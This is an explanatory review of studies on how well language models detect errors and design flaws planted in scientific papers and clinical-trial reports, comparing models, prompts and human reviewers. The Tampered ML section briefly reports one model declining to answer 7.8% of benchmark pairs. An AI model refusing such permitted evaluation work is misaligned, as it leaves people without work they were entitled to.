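Combining several models' comments raises recall in both tests. The six models in OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the errors, compared with 71.6% for GPT-5.5 alone. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together caught 91 errors and all the systems together caught 93, compared with 71 for the best one alone.

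Some models add much more than others when their reviews are pooled. In OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 averaged about six paragraphs per altered paper that only it commented on, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged fewer than one. In Litvak's test, Refine.ink, a commercial review tool, added the most when combined with the best single model, but it cost about $50 per paper.

A pool also gives an author far more to read. The systems in Litvak's table together made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, compared with 51 from the best system alone. On the conference papers, the six models in OpenAIReview together made about 77 comments per paper. Removing duplicates would shorten these lists, but the author would still have to work out which comments matter.

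Running one model repeatedly might achieve some of the same gain as pooling different models, as it did for o3 on SPOT. But when Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times, the extra runs caught nothing new. If that holds more widely, pooling works because different models catch different errors, and rerunning the best model will not replace it.

### Obvious errors and serious errors

In their audit, Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on 30 unaltered preprints and also tested reviewers on altered copies of the same papers. The copies contained 357 planted errors in total. Each copy had one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one general error. The researchers graded each error as subtle, clear or blatant.

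Most reviewers detected errors more often when the errors were more blatant. The strongest reviewers found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Two small open-weight models trained for reviewing or error detection found less than 5% of even the blatant ones. The reviewers ranked in much the same order at every level of subtlety, so the strong reviewers' lead was not limited to subtle errors.

These grades describe how obvious an error is, which has little to do with how much damage it does. In one blatant case, an abstract claims results for 140 dwarf galaxies, while the paper analyses 14. Correcting the number would leave the paper's conclusions intact. The subtle errors include "affect" for "effect" and a doubled coefficient in a physics equation, which could make every result that depends on it wrong. The audit therefore can't show whether reviewers are better at finding fundamental flaws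 than minor ones.

The audit does show how much strong models can differ. The next table gives the share of planted errors that three leading models found with the audit's short prompt (one sentence) and its long prompt (978 lines).

| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
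| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 50 points and Claude Opus 4.7 by at least 20 in both fields. In the zero-shot test by Nguyen and colleagues, however, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were less than 6 points apart. Differences in the papers, errors and prompts may all help explain the difference between the two tests. Nguyen and colleagues asked for every issue the model could find, while Zubeldia and colleagues asked for a referee report. Like GPT-4 in Liu and Shah's pilot, some newer models seem to need explicit instructions to check a paper thoroughly.

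The long prompt helped the weakest model most, just as OpenAIReview usually helped cheap models more than strong ones. The long prompt also changed how models used their tools. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, which lets the model write and run code. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 Python scripts to check the astrophysics papers and found 91.1% of the numerical errors. With the short prompt, it had the same tools but wrote no scripts and found 42.2%.

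Citation errors in astrophysics were the hardest to catch, because a reviewer often has to read the cited paper to notice them. No general-purpose model found more than 27%, even in Claude Code, which could retrieve the cited papers but never did. Skepthical, a review system by Zubeldia and colleagues that always retrieves them, found 46.7%. Skepthical's advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models had already been trained on the literature.

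### How far planted errors resemble natural ones

The researchers who plant errors also decide how hard the errors are to find. Litvak discarded a first set that models found too easily, and Xi and colleagues kept only about 5% of the errors GPT-5 wrote. In FLAWS, GPT-5's errors were harder to find than Gemini's, but in *PaperAudit-Bench*, where eight models planted errors, GPT-5's were the easiest, with an average detection rate of 62%, compared with 43% for Grok 4's. A score of 39% or 72% on planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how many natural errors the same model would find.

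Comparisons between models on the same errors are more reliable. GPT-5.5 scored higher than any other single model in all three 2026 tests that included it. Models from Google or Anthropic wrote or helped to write the errors in each test, so GPT-5.5 was not simply detecting errors it had generated.

Even these comparisons may favour models that are good at spotting contradictions. The filter in the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues checked edits for a conflict with something else in the paper or a mistake that was obvious from the passage itself. Natural errors often cause no such conflict. If a bug in a team's code doubles every result, the doubled numbers appear consistently in the tables, the text and the abstract.

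Small models trained to find planted errors can learn a narrow skill. Tu and colleagues trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on the errors in their benchmark, then tested it on single sections of other papers with errors planted in the same way. It found 57.1% of them, and 63.7% of its reports were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro found more (75.4%), but only 27.3% of its reports matched a planted error. In Zubeldia and colleagues' audit, the *PaperAudit-Bench* detector found less than 3% of the errors in either field. The audit used whole papers, which are harder to search than single sections, but such a large drop suggests that the detector had mostly learned to recognise one style of planted error.

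Test designers also need to know which errors are common in real papers. Litvak planted errors evenly across categories because nobody knows the natural mix, and suggests a way to estimate it. An AI reviewer would look for errors in ordinary papers, and researchers would raise the count in each category to allow for the errors it misses. If it catches 10% of the planted errors in a category, they would multiply its count by ten. Litvak points out that this fails for errors that no system catches, because their count would be zero. The method also assumes that the reviewer catches natural errors as often as planted ones, which is uncertain.

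Some flaws may be hard to plant. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls, inadequate experiments and lack of novelty because these rarely have a clear right answer. Tu and colleagues came closer to testing such flaws by planting exaggerated claims. These were harder for models to detect than contradictions or gaps in logic, and models missed errors most often in the abstract, where authors say what their work has shown.

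## Whether an ordinary review reacts to broken reasoning

A model that finds an error when asked to look for errors may still omit it from an ordinary review. Many error tests ask for errors directly. In FLAWS, for example, Xi and colleagues asked models for the passages with the most serious errors. A review also has to summarize the paper, list its strengths, comment on its clarity and novelty, and often give a score. In Liu and Shah's pilot, GPT-4 caught a false theorem only when asked to check the claims, but that test used one very short paper. Later studies made the same comparison on full-length papers.

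### Pairs of sound and broken papers

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025, published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2026), Dycke and Gurevych broke the reasoning in papers and compared reviews of each paper before and after the change. They describe an empirical paper as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support a finding, which is the paper's contribution. Judging the method takes outside knowledge, but a reader can check the later links from the paper alone, so they broke only those.

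They started with 133 accepted papers from conferences on AI and natural language processing. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted each paper's chain and then damaged it in one of three ways:

- It changed a finding, by presenting a correlation as a cause, reversing cause and effect, or removing a condition on the claim.
- It added a result to a conclusion that the paper's experiments had not produced.
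- It weakened or negated a result, so that the conclusion no longer followed.

One of the papers reports that a training method called MFT raised accuracy by 5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The broken version also claims "an even greater improvement of 7%", which nothing in the paper's experiments supports.

Dycke and Gurevych made 391 broken versions and 540 control versions with the logic intact. For some controls, a model switched sentences between active and passive voice, switched between American and British spelling, or added small language mistakes. Other controls had a different layout. The controls were necessary because any edit to a paper can change the review a model writes. They altered slightly more text than the broken versions did, so heavier editing could not explain a stronger reaction to the broken versions.

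Three researchers checked a sample of 92 broken versions and judged that about 90% of the edits harmed the paper's soundness, though they often disagreed about this. They did not rate how serious the harm was. In the MFT paper, the 5% gain still holds, so the added claim is an exaggeration, not a fundamental flaw. A sensible reviewer might object to it without changing the score.

### No significant change in the reviews

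Dycke and Gurevych tested 12 review generators between May and July 2025. Nine were single prompts to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model or Microsoft's Phi-4. Some of these prompts included the conference's reviewing guidelines. The tenth, TreeReview, breaks a review into a tree of smaller questions. The other two, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, are small models trained on peer reviews.

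For each altered paper, they measured three differences from the review of the original:

- the change in the number of comments related to soundness
- the change in the share of statements that were positive
- the change in the overall score

When a paper's logic is broken, a good reviewer should write more about soundness, praise the paper less and give it a lower score. A change of spelling should hardly affect the review. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 12 generators reacted significantly differently to broken logic than to the control edits on any of these three measures.

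To compare the generators, Dycke and Gurevych calculated

z = |average change for broken versions − average change for controls| / standard deviation of the change for controls

and averaged it over the three measures. Reviewer2 scored highest, at 0.126, and GPT-4.1 came second with 0.078. As a check on the method, they also built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered the score. It scored 1.702, and all three of its measures changed significantly.

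The artificial reviewer was an easier case, though, because its reviews were paraphrases of a single review, with a comment on the flaw added where needed. A single added comment is much harder to detect when the rest of the review changes too. On average, 96% of the distinct points in the artificial reviewer's reviews of an original and a control version appeared in both, compared with only 27% to 57% for the real generators that Dycke and Gurevych examined this way. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) also reports that LLM reviewers react to changes in writing that leave the research unchanged.

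The result rules out a large, consistent reaction but not occasional detection. With 391 broken versions and 540 controls, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about √(1/391 + 1/540) = 0.066 standard deviations, if the reviews are independent and equally variable. The difference has to reach about 0.13 standard deviations to be significant, even before any correction. Suppose the number of soundness comments has a standard deviation of 2, and a generator adds one comment about the flaw in 20% of the broken papers. The average then rises by 0.2 comments, or 0.1 standard deviations, and the test would miss this about two times in three.

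### Counting the errors that reviews mention

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) measured detection directly on 115 of these papers. It counted an error as found if the review mentioned it among the paper's weaknesses. The table shows the share found for each type of damage.

| System | Model | Finding | Result | Conclusion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Scientist-v2 | Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
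| TreeReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| AgentReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| CycleReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| DeepReview | Qwen3-8B, trained | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| ReviewRL | Qwen3-8B, trained | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| ProReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |

The three systems on the large Qwen model mentioned between 15% and 21% of the errors. The models are newer than those Dycke and Gurevych used, so the two results do not conflict, but the earlier test could also have failed to detect a rate this low. Even the best system, which Fang and colleagues built themselves, failed to mention almost three-quarters of the errors.

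Dycke and Gurevych's result does not carry over to the strongest models of 2026. In their audit, Zubeldia and colleagues asked some models for a referee report in a single sentence, with no further instructions. The category closest to broken logic, general errors, includes methods that don't match the results and abstracts that contradict the paper, but also typos. In the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 reported 66.7% of these errors, Claude Opus 4.7 48.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.7%. These models therefore often report errors without being asked to look for them. The audit did not measure whether an error changed a review's recommendation, so it remains unclear whether broken logic would change a strong model's overall verdict.

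### Errors graded by distance from the main claim

Those detection rates count an exaggerated side result the same as a false main claim. *Beyond Imitation*, a study from the company Sakana AI, grades planted errors by how close they are to a paper's main claims. The team started with 257 papers from five AI conferences. For each one, Gemini 2.5 Pro drew a graph whose points are claims, evidence, methods, theorems and implementation details, and whose links show what supports what. A point's distance is the number of links on the shortest path to a main claim, so main claims have distance 0.

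GPT-4.1 then rewrote a paragraph to contradict one point at each distance, which produced 1,164 altered papers with one contradiction each. One paper claims that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can use its own image encoder to defend itself against manipulated images. At distance 0, the altered paper says the encoder is not good enough for this. At distance 3, the altered paper has several different experimental settings, including a limit on the size of image changes that is raised from 4/255 to 8/255.

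The team tested complete review systems without separately asking them to list errors. The o3 model judged whether each review had identified the contradiction. In the table, "Stanford prompt" is the method from the 2023 study of GPT-4 reviews, and MLR (Multi-Layered Review) is the team's own system. The table stops at four links because few papers had points farther away, but the last column covers all distances.

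| System | Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR, any of four reviews | Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4% | 47.2% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 21.5% | 41.0% |
| MLR, one review | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.8% | 32.4% | 19.6% | 14.5% | 12.9% | 28.3% |
| Stanford prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.4% | 22.8% | 7.8% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 16.4% |
| Stanford prompt | GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 6.4% |
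| AI Reviewer | o4-mini | 11.2% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 3.7% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| AgentReview | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 6.3% | 3.8% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 6.0% |

Every system did best on contradictions of a main claim. The team takes this to mean that the distances measure severity well, but it could equally mean that errors near the main claim are easier to see. A sentence saying that CLIP cannot defend itself conflicts with the rest of the paper, while a changed setting may conflict with nothing if the paper states it only once. These distance-0 contradictions also leave the research itself undamaged, because the experiments still support the original claim. Missing one is a serious failure, but catching it doesn't show that a reviewer could recognise an experiment that fails to support its conclusion.

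The contradictions may also be easier to spot than natural errors. In a sample of 50, human raters found that 34% didn't flow naturally from the surrounding text. But the scores may be slightly too low, because o3 recognised only 86.8% of the human-confirmed detections in a sample.

Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4 more than doubled the Stanford prompt's score. The team credits the model, but it also removed the length limit that had cut off long papers, so some of the gain may have come from reading more text. MLR, with the same Claude model, scored even higher. Its three prompts have the model write an outline, then read more closely and point out unsupported assertions, and finally write a review. When the team merged these prompts into one and ran it on a subset of the benchmark, the model still found 24.8% of the contradictions in a single review, so most of MLR's advantage over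 the Stanford prompt does not depend on separate readings.

### The same model with two different requests

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested the effect of the request more directly. The audit used two open-weight models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 ICLR 2026 submissions, which postdate both models' training data. The errors included numbers that conflicted with a table, reversed conclusions and false descriptions of figures. Alharbi left the contradicting evidence in each paper and verified that a reviewer could use it to detect the errors.

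Each model reviewed the papers with an ordinary prompt and with one that also asked it to check numbers against tables and claims against figures.

| Model and input | Ordinary prompt | Verification prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral-Large, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral-Large, text and figures | 14% | 25% |

With the verification prompt, overall detection rose from 12.1% to 22.2%. The models could therefore find some errors that they did not report by default, but they still missed 78%. Alharbi used this prompt only on papers with planted errors, so the study can't show how many false alarms the prompt would cause in sound papers.

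Papers withdrawn from arXiv allow a comparison on natural errors. When Zhang and Abernethy asked o4-mini for critical problems, it found the error named in the author's withdrawal note in 38.0% of papers. In *Beyond Imitation*, AI Reviewer, which also runs on o4-mini, found it in 9.0% of the 211 papers with no more than 30 pages, and MLR found it in 16.1%. The page limit favoured the reviews, since MLR at least did better on shorter papers. But the 29-point gap between the two o4-mini results is an imperfect estimate of the effect of asking for critical problems instead of a review, because AI Reviewer follows a machine learning conference's template although most of the papers are in mathematics and physics, and the two studies may have given the model the text in different forms.

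For stronger models, the effect of the request varies by model and field. In the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, the long checking prompt helped Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields, but it helped GPT-5.5 much more in machine learning than in astrophysics, where the gain was under one point. With an ordinary request, a model can therefore find nearly everything it would find with detailed instructions in one field, but much less in another.

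### Why reviews leave errors out

An error can be missing from a review because the model didn't detect it, or detected it but wrote about something else. If n is the share of errors the model detects, and q is the share of those it reports, then the share of all errors reported is n × q.

ProReviewer's log makes it possible to estimate both how often it detects an error and how often it reports one it has detected. The system records claims, questions and notes as it reads, and every strength or weakness in its review must cite a log entry. It reported 27% of the damaged conclusions. Fang and colleagues then examined 50 that it had missed and found the inconsistency in the log in 44% of cases, although the review had given priority to other weaknesses. If that sample is typical, the log contained 27% + 0.44 × 73% = 59% of these errors, and fewer than half of those reached the review. For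 damaged conclusions, failing to report logged errors was therefore about as large a problem as failing to detect errors.

Review templates can encourage this kind of selection. MLR's final prompt instructs the model to pick out a few points and ignore unrealistic experimental results, so a model that followed it would leave out an implausible result even after noticing it. Templates can also lead to unsupported comments. Alharbi's review form had a field for criticism of figures and tables, with an instruction to write "not assessable" if figures were unavailable, but half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had not received. The evidence that official guidelines make matters worse is weaker. Dycke and Gurevych suggest that guidelines may distract the models, because three of the four models tested both with and without them had a lower z with them. But all of those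 values were below 0.08, too small to support a conclusion.

**Imitation of human reviews** is another possible cause, because human reviewers also miss errors and spend much of their time on clarity and novelty. The best evidence comes from Fang and colleagues, who compared four systems built on the same 8-billion-parameter model and trained on the same papers. CycleReviewer and DeepReview, which learned by copying example reviews, found 2% and 5% of the errors. ReviewRL, whose training also rewarded technical depth and comments tied to specific parts of the paper, found 17%. This suggests that copying reviews is a poor way to teach error detection, though the systems differed in other ways too. Fang and colleagues did not report a score for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether copying reviews made it worse or just did not improve it.

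The review systems in *Beyond Imitation* give weaker support, because resembling human reviewers less did not make a system better at finding errors. AgentReview, which simulates a conference's reviewers, authors and chairs, came closest to human reviewers in the topics of its criticisms and found only 6.0% of the contradictions. AI Reviewer's criticisms were the furthest from human ones, and it found only 6.5%.

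**Limited cross-checking** explains many of the errors that models never noticed. In about half of the cases where it missed a damaged result, ProReviewer had not checked the altered value against the relevant table or figure. In one case, a changed table entry meant a paper's method no longer beat a rival, but ProReviewer still logged the text's claim of improvement as supported.

Alharbi's results by type of error suggest the same thing. With the ordinary prompt and text alone, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with p = 0.08, which a reader can often reject from the sentence alone. It caught 36% of the numbers that conflicted with another part of the paper, and Qwen2.5-VL caught 1%. Neither model ever caught a reversed trend, such as a sentence saying accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

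## Flawed study designs in clinical trials and machine learning

Many of the planted errors in earlier tests contradicted something else in the paper, but a paper about a badly designed study may contain no contradiction. It can accurately describe what the researchers did, even though their design could never have answered their question. To notice the flaw, a reviewer has to know how such a study should work. SPOT contained only two errors in experimental setup.

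Two studies from October 2026 tested far more flaws of this kind. The best model found nearly all the flaws in reports of clinical trials, but for machine learning experiments, the best models often judged a flawed design to be sounder than the original.

### What human reviewers found in 2008

The clinical test repeats an experiment at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 of the journal's reviewers the same three papers, one after another, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors that the researchers had inserted. The papers reported randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. All three trials had already been published, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, and the researchers removed the authors' names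 and other identifying details. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper.

On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often found biased randomisation, which is a fundamental flaw because it can make an ineffective treatment appear to work. Suppose a doctor can see which treatment the next patient will get, and holds back frail patients until a place in the control group comes up. Fit patients recover 90% of the time and frail ones 50%, whatever the treatment. If 70% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group are fit, then 78% of the treatment group and 62% of the control group will recover, giving the drug an apparent benefit of 16 percentage points.

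Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers for each of the three papers. Most reviewers who would have let a paper through therefore did not mention an error that could invalidate its main result. Schroter and colleagues advise editors not to assume that reviewers will detect most major errors, particularly those related to the study's context.

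Schroter and colleagues gave one group of reviewers face-to-face training and another a self-taught course, but neither did much better than the untrained group. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

### The same errors, given to 15 models

In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint in which 15 language models attempted the same task. Two news reports give its main figures: Gomenyuk (2026), *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, in the Russian science magazine N + 1, and *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, in Poland's Geekweek.

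| Reviewer | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers, 2008 | about 27% |
| Weakest of the 15 models | 53% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% |

The *BMJ* reviewers found about 31% of the major errors across the three papers, so the 27% figure for human reviewers probably covers all 14 errors in each paper. If so, the reviewers found only about one of the five minor errors per paper.

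The models were also much faster, averaging 1.4 to 16.3 minutes per paper. In the *BMJ* trial, trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and untrained reviewers spent 109, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

Model strength mattered, since the best model found nearly twice as many errors as the weakest. Gomenyuk doesn't break the results down by type of error, so it is unclear whether the weaker models struggled with the same contextual errors as the human reviewers.

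The models could have seen the old papers in training. A model trained on the original trial report might detect the researchers' changes, and one trained on accounts of the 2008 experiment might look for the same errors. Rust's team therefore assembled a second set of papers from randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Geekweek reports that Opus 5.5 found up to 99% of the errors in these newer papers. (Gomenyuk gives only the 99% figure, as the detection rate for serious errors.) Since the score did not fall, Opus 5.5 cannot have depended on remembering the three old papers. But the types of error stayed the same, so a model trained on the 2008 list would still have had an advantage.

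### How far the comparison with humans can be trusted

The models had several advantages over the *BMJ* reviewers. One is that the reviewers did not know the papers contained planted errors. They were writing ordinary reviews, and a reviewer who finds biased randomisation has enough reason to reject a paper and may not list eight more errors, which the test then counts as missed. If Rust's team asked the models specifically for methodological errors, the two groups had different tasks. Alharbi's models found nearly twice as many errors when the prompt asked them to verify the paper's claims. These differences don't excuse the reviewers who missed the biased randomisation and did not recommend rejection.

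Journals also rarely depend on one reviewer. Three reviewers who each found 27% of the errors would together find at most 61% (1 − 0.73³) if they worked independently. They would probably find fewer, because some errors are much easier to see than others and the reviewers would tend to notice the same ones. A panel of three might therefore match the weakest model, but not GPT-6 Luna or the models above it.

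Two Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing which model had written each one. They may still have graded reviews written in a style like their own more leniently, which makes the two-point lead of the top scorer, Opus 5.5 (also a Claude model), over GPT-6.1 Sol unreliable. Such a bias could hardly explain the gap between models and humans, because OpenAI's models also scored far above 27%. But a lenient grader could raise every model's score. For example, a grader has to decide whether "the randomisation is poorly described" counts as finding the error, when it is a much weaker criticism than "the doctors could choose who got the drug".

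The most important figure missing from Gomenyuk's report is the number of false alarms, which matters more than usual in this test. In the 2008 papers, every trial contained 14 errors, all of standard kinds. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* gives reviewers a mnemonic for the main sources of bias, starting with whether the allocation was random and concealed, whether the groups were similar at the outset, and whether the trial followed up enough of its patients. A reviewer that made the same 14 complaints about every trial could score close to 100% without reading any of the trials. Only a test on sound trials could distinguish that reviewer from a good one.

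On *SciReview* (2026), a benchmark of planted errors, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, more than any other model tested. Under a rule that disqualified any run with a false positive, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. If GPT-5.4 found about as many errors in every run, about five in six of its runs contained at least one false positive.

Gomenyuk adds that an error in a paper does not prove that the study was badly flawed. A trial may have had ethical approval that its authors forgot to mention, or used a sound randomisation method that they described badly. Neither an LLM nor a human reviewer can tell from the paper alone whether the study was flawed or only its description, so it is useful to ask the authors.

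Even with these reservations, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLM reviewers offer only surface comments. Biased randomisation is a fundamental flaw in a trial, and a model that finds 96% of the errors in a list must find most of the serious ones. The result shows that strong models know the standard ways trials go wrong, but it is weaker evidence that they can find flaws that depend on the details of one experiment.

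### One flaw in a machine learning experiment

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested models on flaws that depend on such details. Their benchmark has 1,858 pairs of experiment designs, drawn from 981 papers that leading machine learning conferences had selected for special presentation. Each pair contains a description of an experiment from one of the papers and the same description with one methodological flaw added. A model reads both, along with the research question and hypothesis, and chooses the sounder design.

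Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the facts of each experiment, wrote them up as a proposal, planned a flaw and edited the proposal to include it. Further checks removed pairs of original and edited proposals if the edit matched another experiment in the paper, did not change what a researcher would do, or was recognizable from odd wording. The flaw also had to be detectable without the original paper. A typical proposal is about 1,050 words long, and the edit changes about 20 of them (2%).

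Ebadian and colleagues sorted the flaws into eight types. Six of them appear below, with invented examples.

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | Something else changes along with the method being tested | The new method also trains on more data |
| Blocked mechanism | The setup removes the situation in which the method would help | The team tests a memory module on texts too short to need one |
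| Measurement mismatch | The metric or baseline does not fit the claim | The team claims greater honesty but measures politeness |
| Unfair comparison | One method gets an advantage | The new method gets 50 rounds of tuning and its rival gets five |
| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | The conditions of a theorem no longer hold | The team applies a bound for independent samples to consecutive video frames |
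| Data leakage | The method uses information it should not have | The team chooses settings by their scores on the test data |

The other two types are degenerate comparisons, which have become trivial, and circular evaluations, such as grading a model with the same program that trained it. Confounded comparisons make up 20.5% of the pairs, unmet prerequisites 7.8% and data leakage 2.8%. The invented tutoring study had a measurement mismatch because it measured practice instead of understanding.

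Data leakage can be harmful even when it looks like routine tuning. Suppose a team tries 20 settings of a new method on a test set of 500 questions, and each setting has a true accuracy of 80%. Chance alone typically moves each score by about 1.8 points. If these variations are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 83%. An equally accurate rival method, run only once, will score about 80%, so the new method will seem three points better.

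### Choosing the flawed design after seeing the flaw

Each model judged every pair twice, once with the original design first and once with it second. Ebadian and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the original both times. Random guessing would score 25%.

Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest, or 73.5% overall if the pairs it declined count as wrong. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 69%, calculated from the number of pairs that each combination of the three solved. Opus 4.6, which wrote the flaws, scored only 43%. If it was also one of the models that Ebadian and colleagues used to filter out easy pairs, that would have lowered its score.

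A model that gets a pair right in only one order has chosen the same position both times. The next table shows how often this happened, calculated from the published counts. The last column shows how often the model's reasoning in the order it got right identified the planted flaw and why it mattered, as judged by Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Pairs right in only one order | Of these, planted flaw identified |
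|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 89% |
| Grok 4.3 | 21% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 92% |

The models were therefore not just guessing when they chose correctly in only one order. On almost half of the pairs, Opus 4.6 chose the original in one order and the flawed design in the other, and in most of these cases it had explained the flaw correctly once. The correct choice usually came when the model read the original first. Ebadian and colleagues suggest that reading the flawed design first may distort a model's view of what the original should look like, but they have no clear explanation.

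The models' reasoning shows what went wrong in some of these cases. In one pair, the flawed design excluded certain failures when calculating a system's win rate. This can change the result substantially. For example, a system that wins 42 of 100 contests and breaks down in 30 has a win rate of 42% if the breakdowns count and 60% if they don't. The model wrote that the exclusion "raises a red flag" when the original design came first, but that it solved the problem perfectly when the original came second.

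Models also took detail as a sign of rigour. One noticed that the captions in a flawed design leaked information to the system under test, but preferred the design because the leak was "explicitly disclosed which is preferable to an unspecified procedure". Others defended a flaw because it was common practice in the field, or repeated the justification given in the flawed design. Some criticised both designs but did not identify which criticism was decisive.

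The models detected these flaws but misjudged how serious they were. ProReviewer's log had already shown that a model can notice an inconsistency and leave it out of the review. Here the models wrote the flaw down, often with the right explanation, but treated it as acceptable or even as an advantage. A review written this way could mention a fundamental flaw in passing and still recommend acceptance.

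Ebadian and colleagues tried several ways to correct this on 896 hard pairs. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both did better when told in the prompt that one design contained a deliberate flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw, but a real reviewer would not have that information. Both models also improved when they received separate critiques of each design, sorted into critical, notable and minor concerns, with no hint that either design had been altered. A review system could produce such critiques itself.

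Longer reasoning helped every model with an adjustable reasoning setting, but the gains shrank as the reasoning grew. It did not make up for a weaker model, since Opus 5 at its lowest setting did at least as well as most other models at their highest.

### One design at a time

A reviewer of a real paper has no sound version to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues came closer to this situation by showing the models one design at a time and asking for a soundness score from 0 to 100. Each model scored each design three times, and a pair counted as correct if the original had the higher average score. Random guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

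Every model scored 4 to 19 points lower than when it compared the two designs directly. Opus 5 was again the best, with 68.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.6%. If Opus 5 always ranked the original higher when it noticed the flaw, and did so half the time when it didn't, it noticed the flaw in only about 38% of the pairs.

Even that result may overstate the models' ability, because a difference of a single point was enough for a correct answer. The instructions reserved scores below 10 for designs with problems such as data leakage, and scores of 30 to 49 for designs with at least one substantial threat to their validity. A model that understood how serious a flaw was should therefore have scored the flawed design much lower.

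Each model's results on the same pair were also only weakly correlated between the two tests (0.17 to 0.26). How well a model compares designs is therefore a poor guide to whether it will catch a particular flaw when it reviews one design alone.

### When experts disagree about the flaw

Some of the models' answers may have been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate-level training in machine learning review 210 pairs, one person per pair. The reviewers first saw the two designs with the differences highlighted and chose the sounder one. They then learned which design was the original and what the flaw was meant to be, and judged whether the flaw was real and serious enough to make the original clearly better.

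The reviewers accepted 166 of the flaws, called 27 ambiguous and rejected 17. The sample overrepresented pairs that strong models had got wrong. After adjusting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). The reviewers accepted only 66% of the pairs that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 had all got wrong.

About 260 of the benchmark's 1,858 pairs probably have no valid flaw, so a perfect reviewer would not score 100%. This makes the best scores look better. Opus 5 failed about 410 pairs, but nobody knows how many of those have no valid flaw.

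The estimate of doubtful pairs could also be too low. Before learning the answer, the human reviewers chose the original in only 59% of the pairs. They chose the flawed design in 73 pairs, and after seeing the explanation they accepted the flaw as valid in 46 of those. Some reviewers had presumably missed a real problem, while others may have deferred to the answer they were given. Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating the 59% as a human score, because the pairs were harder than average and the first choice was mainly meant to make people read both designs closely.

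When the reviewers did not accept an edit as a flaw, they usually agreed that it had changed the method but thought the new version was a reasonable alternative or a trade-off. Machine learning has fewer settled rules about design than clinical trials do. Almost any expert would object to a doctor choosing which patients get the drug, but experts can reasonably disagree about which baseline is fair.

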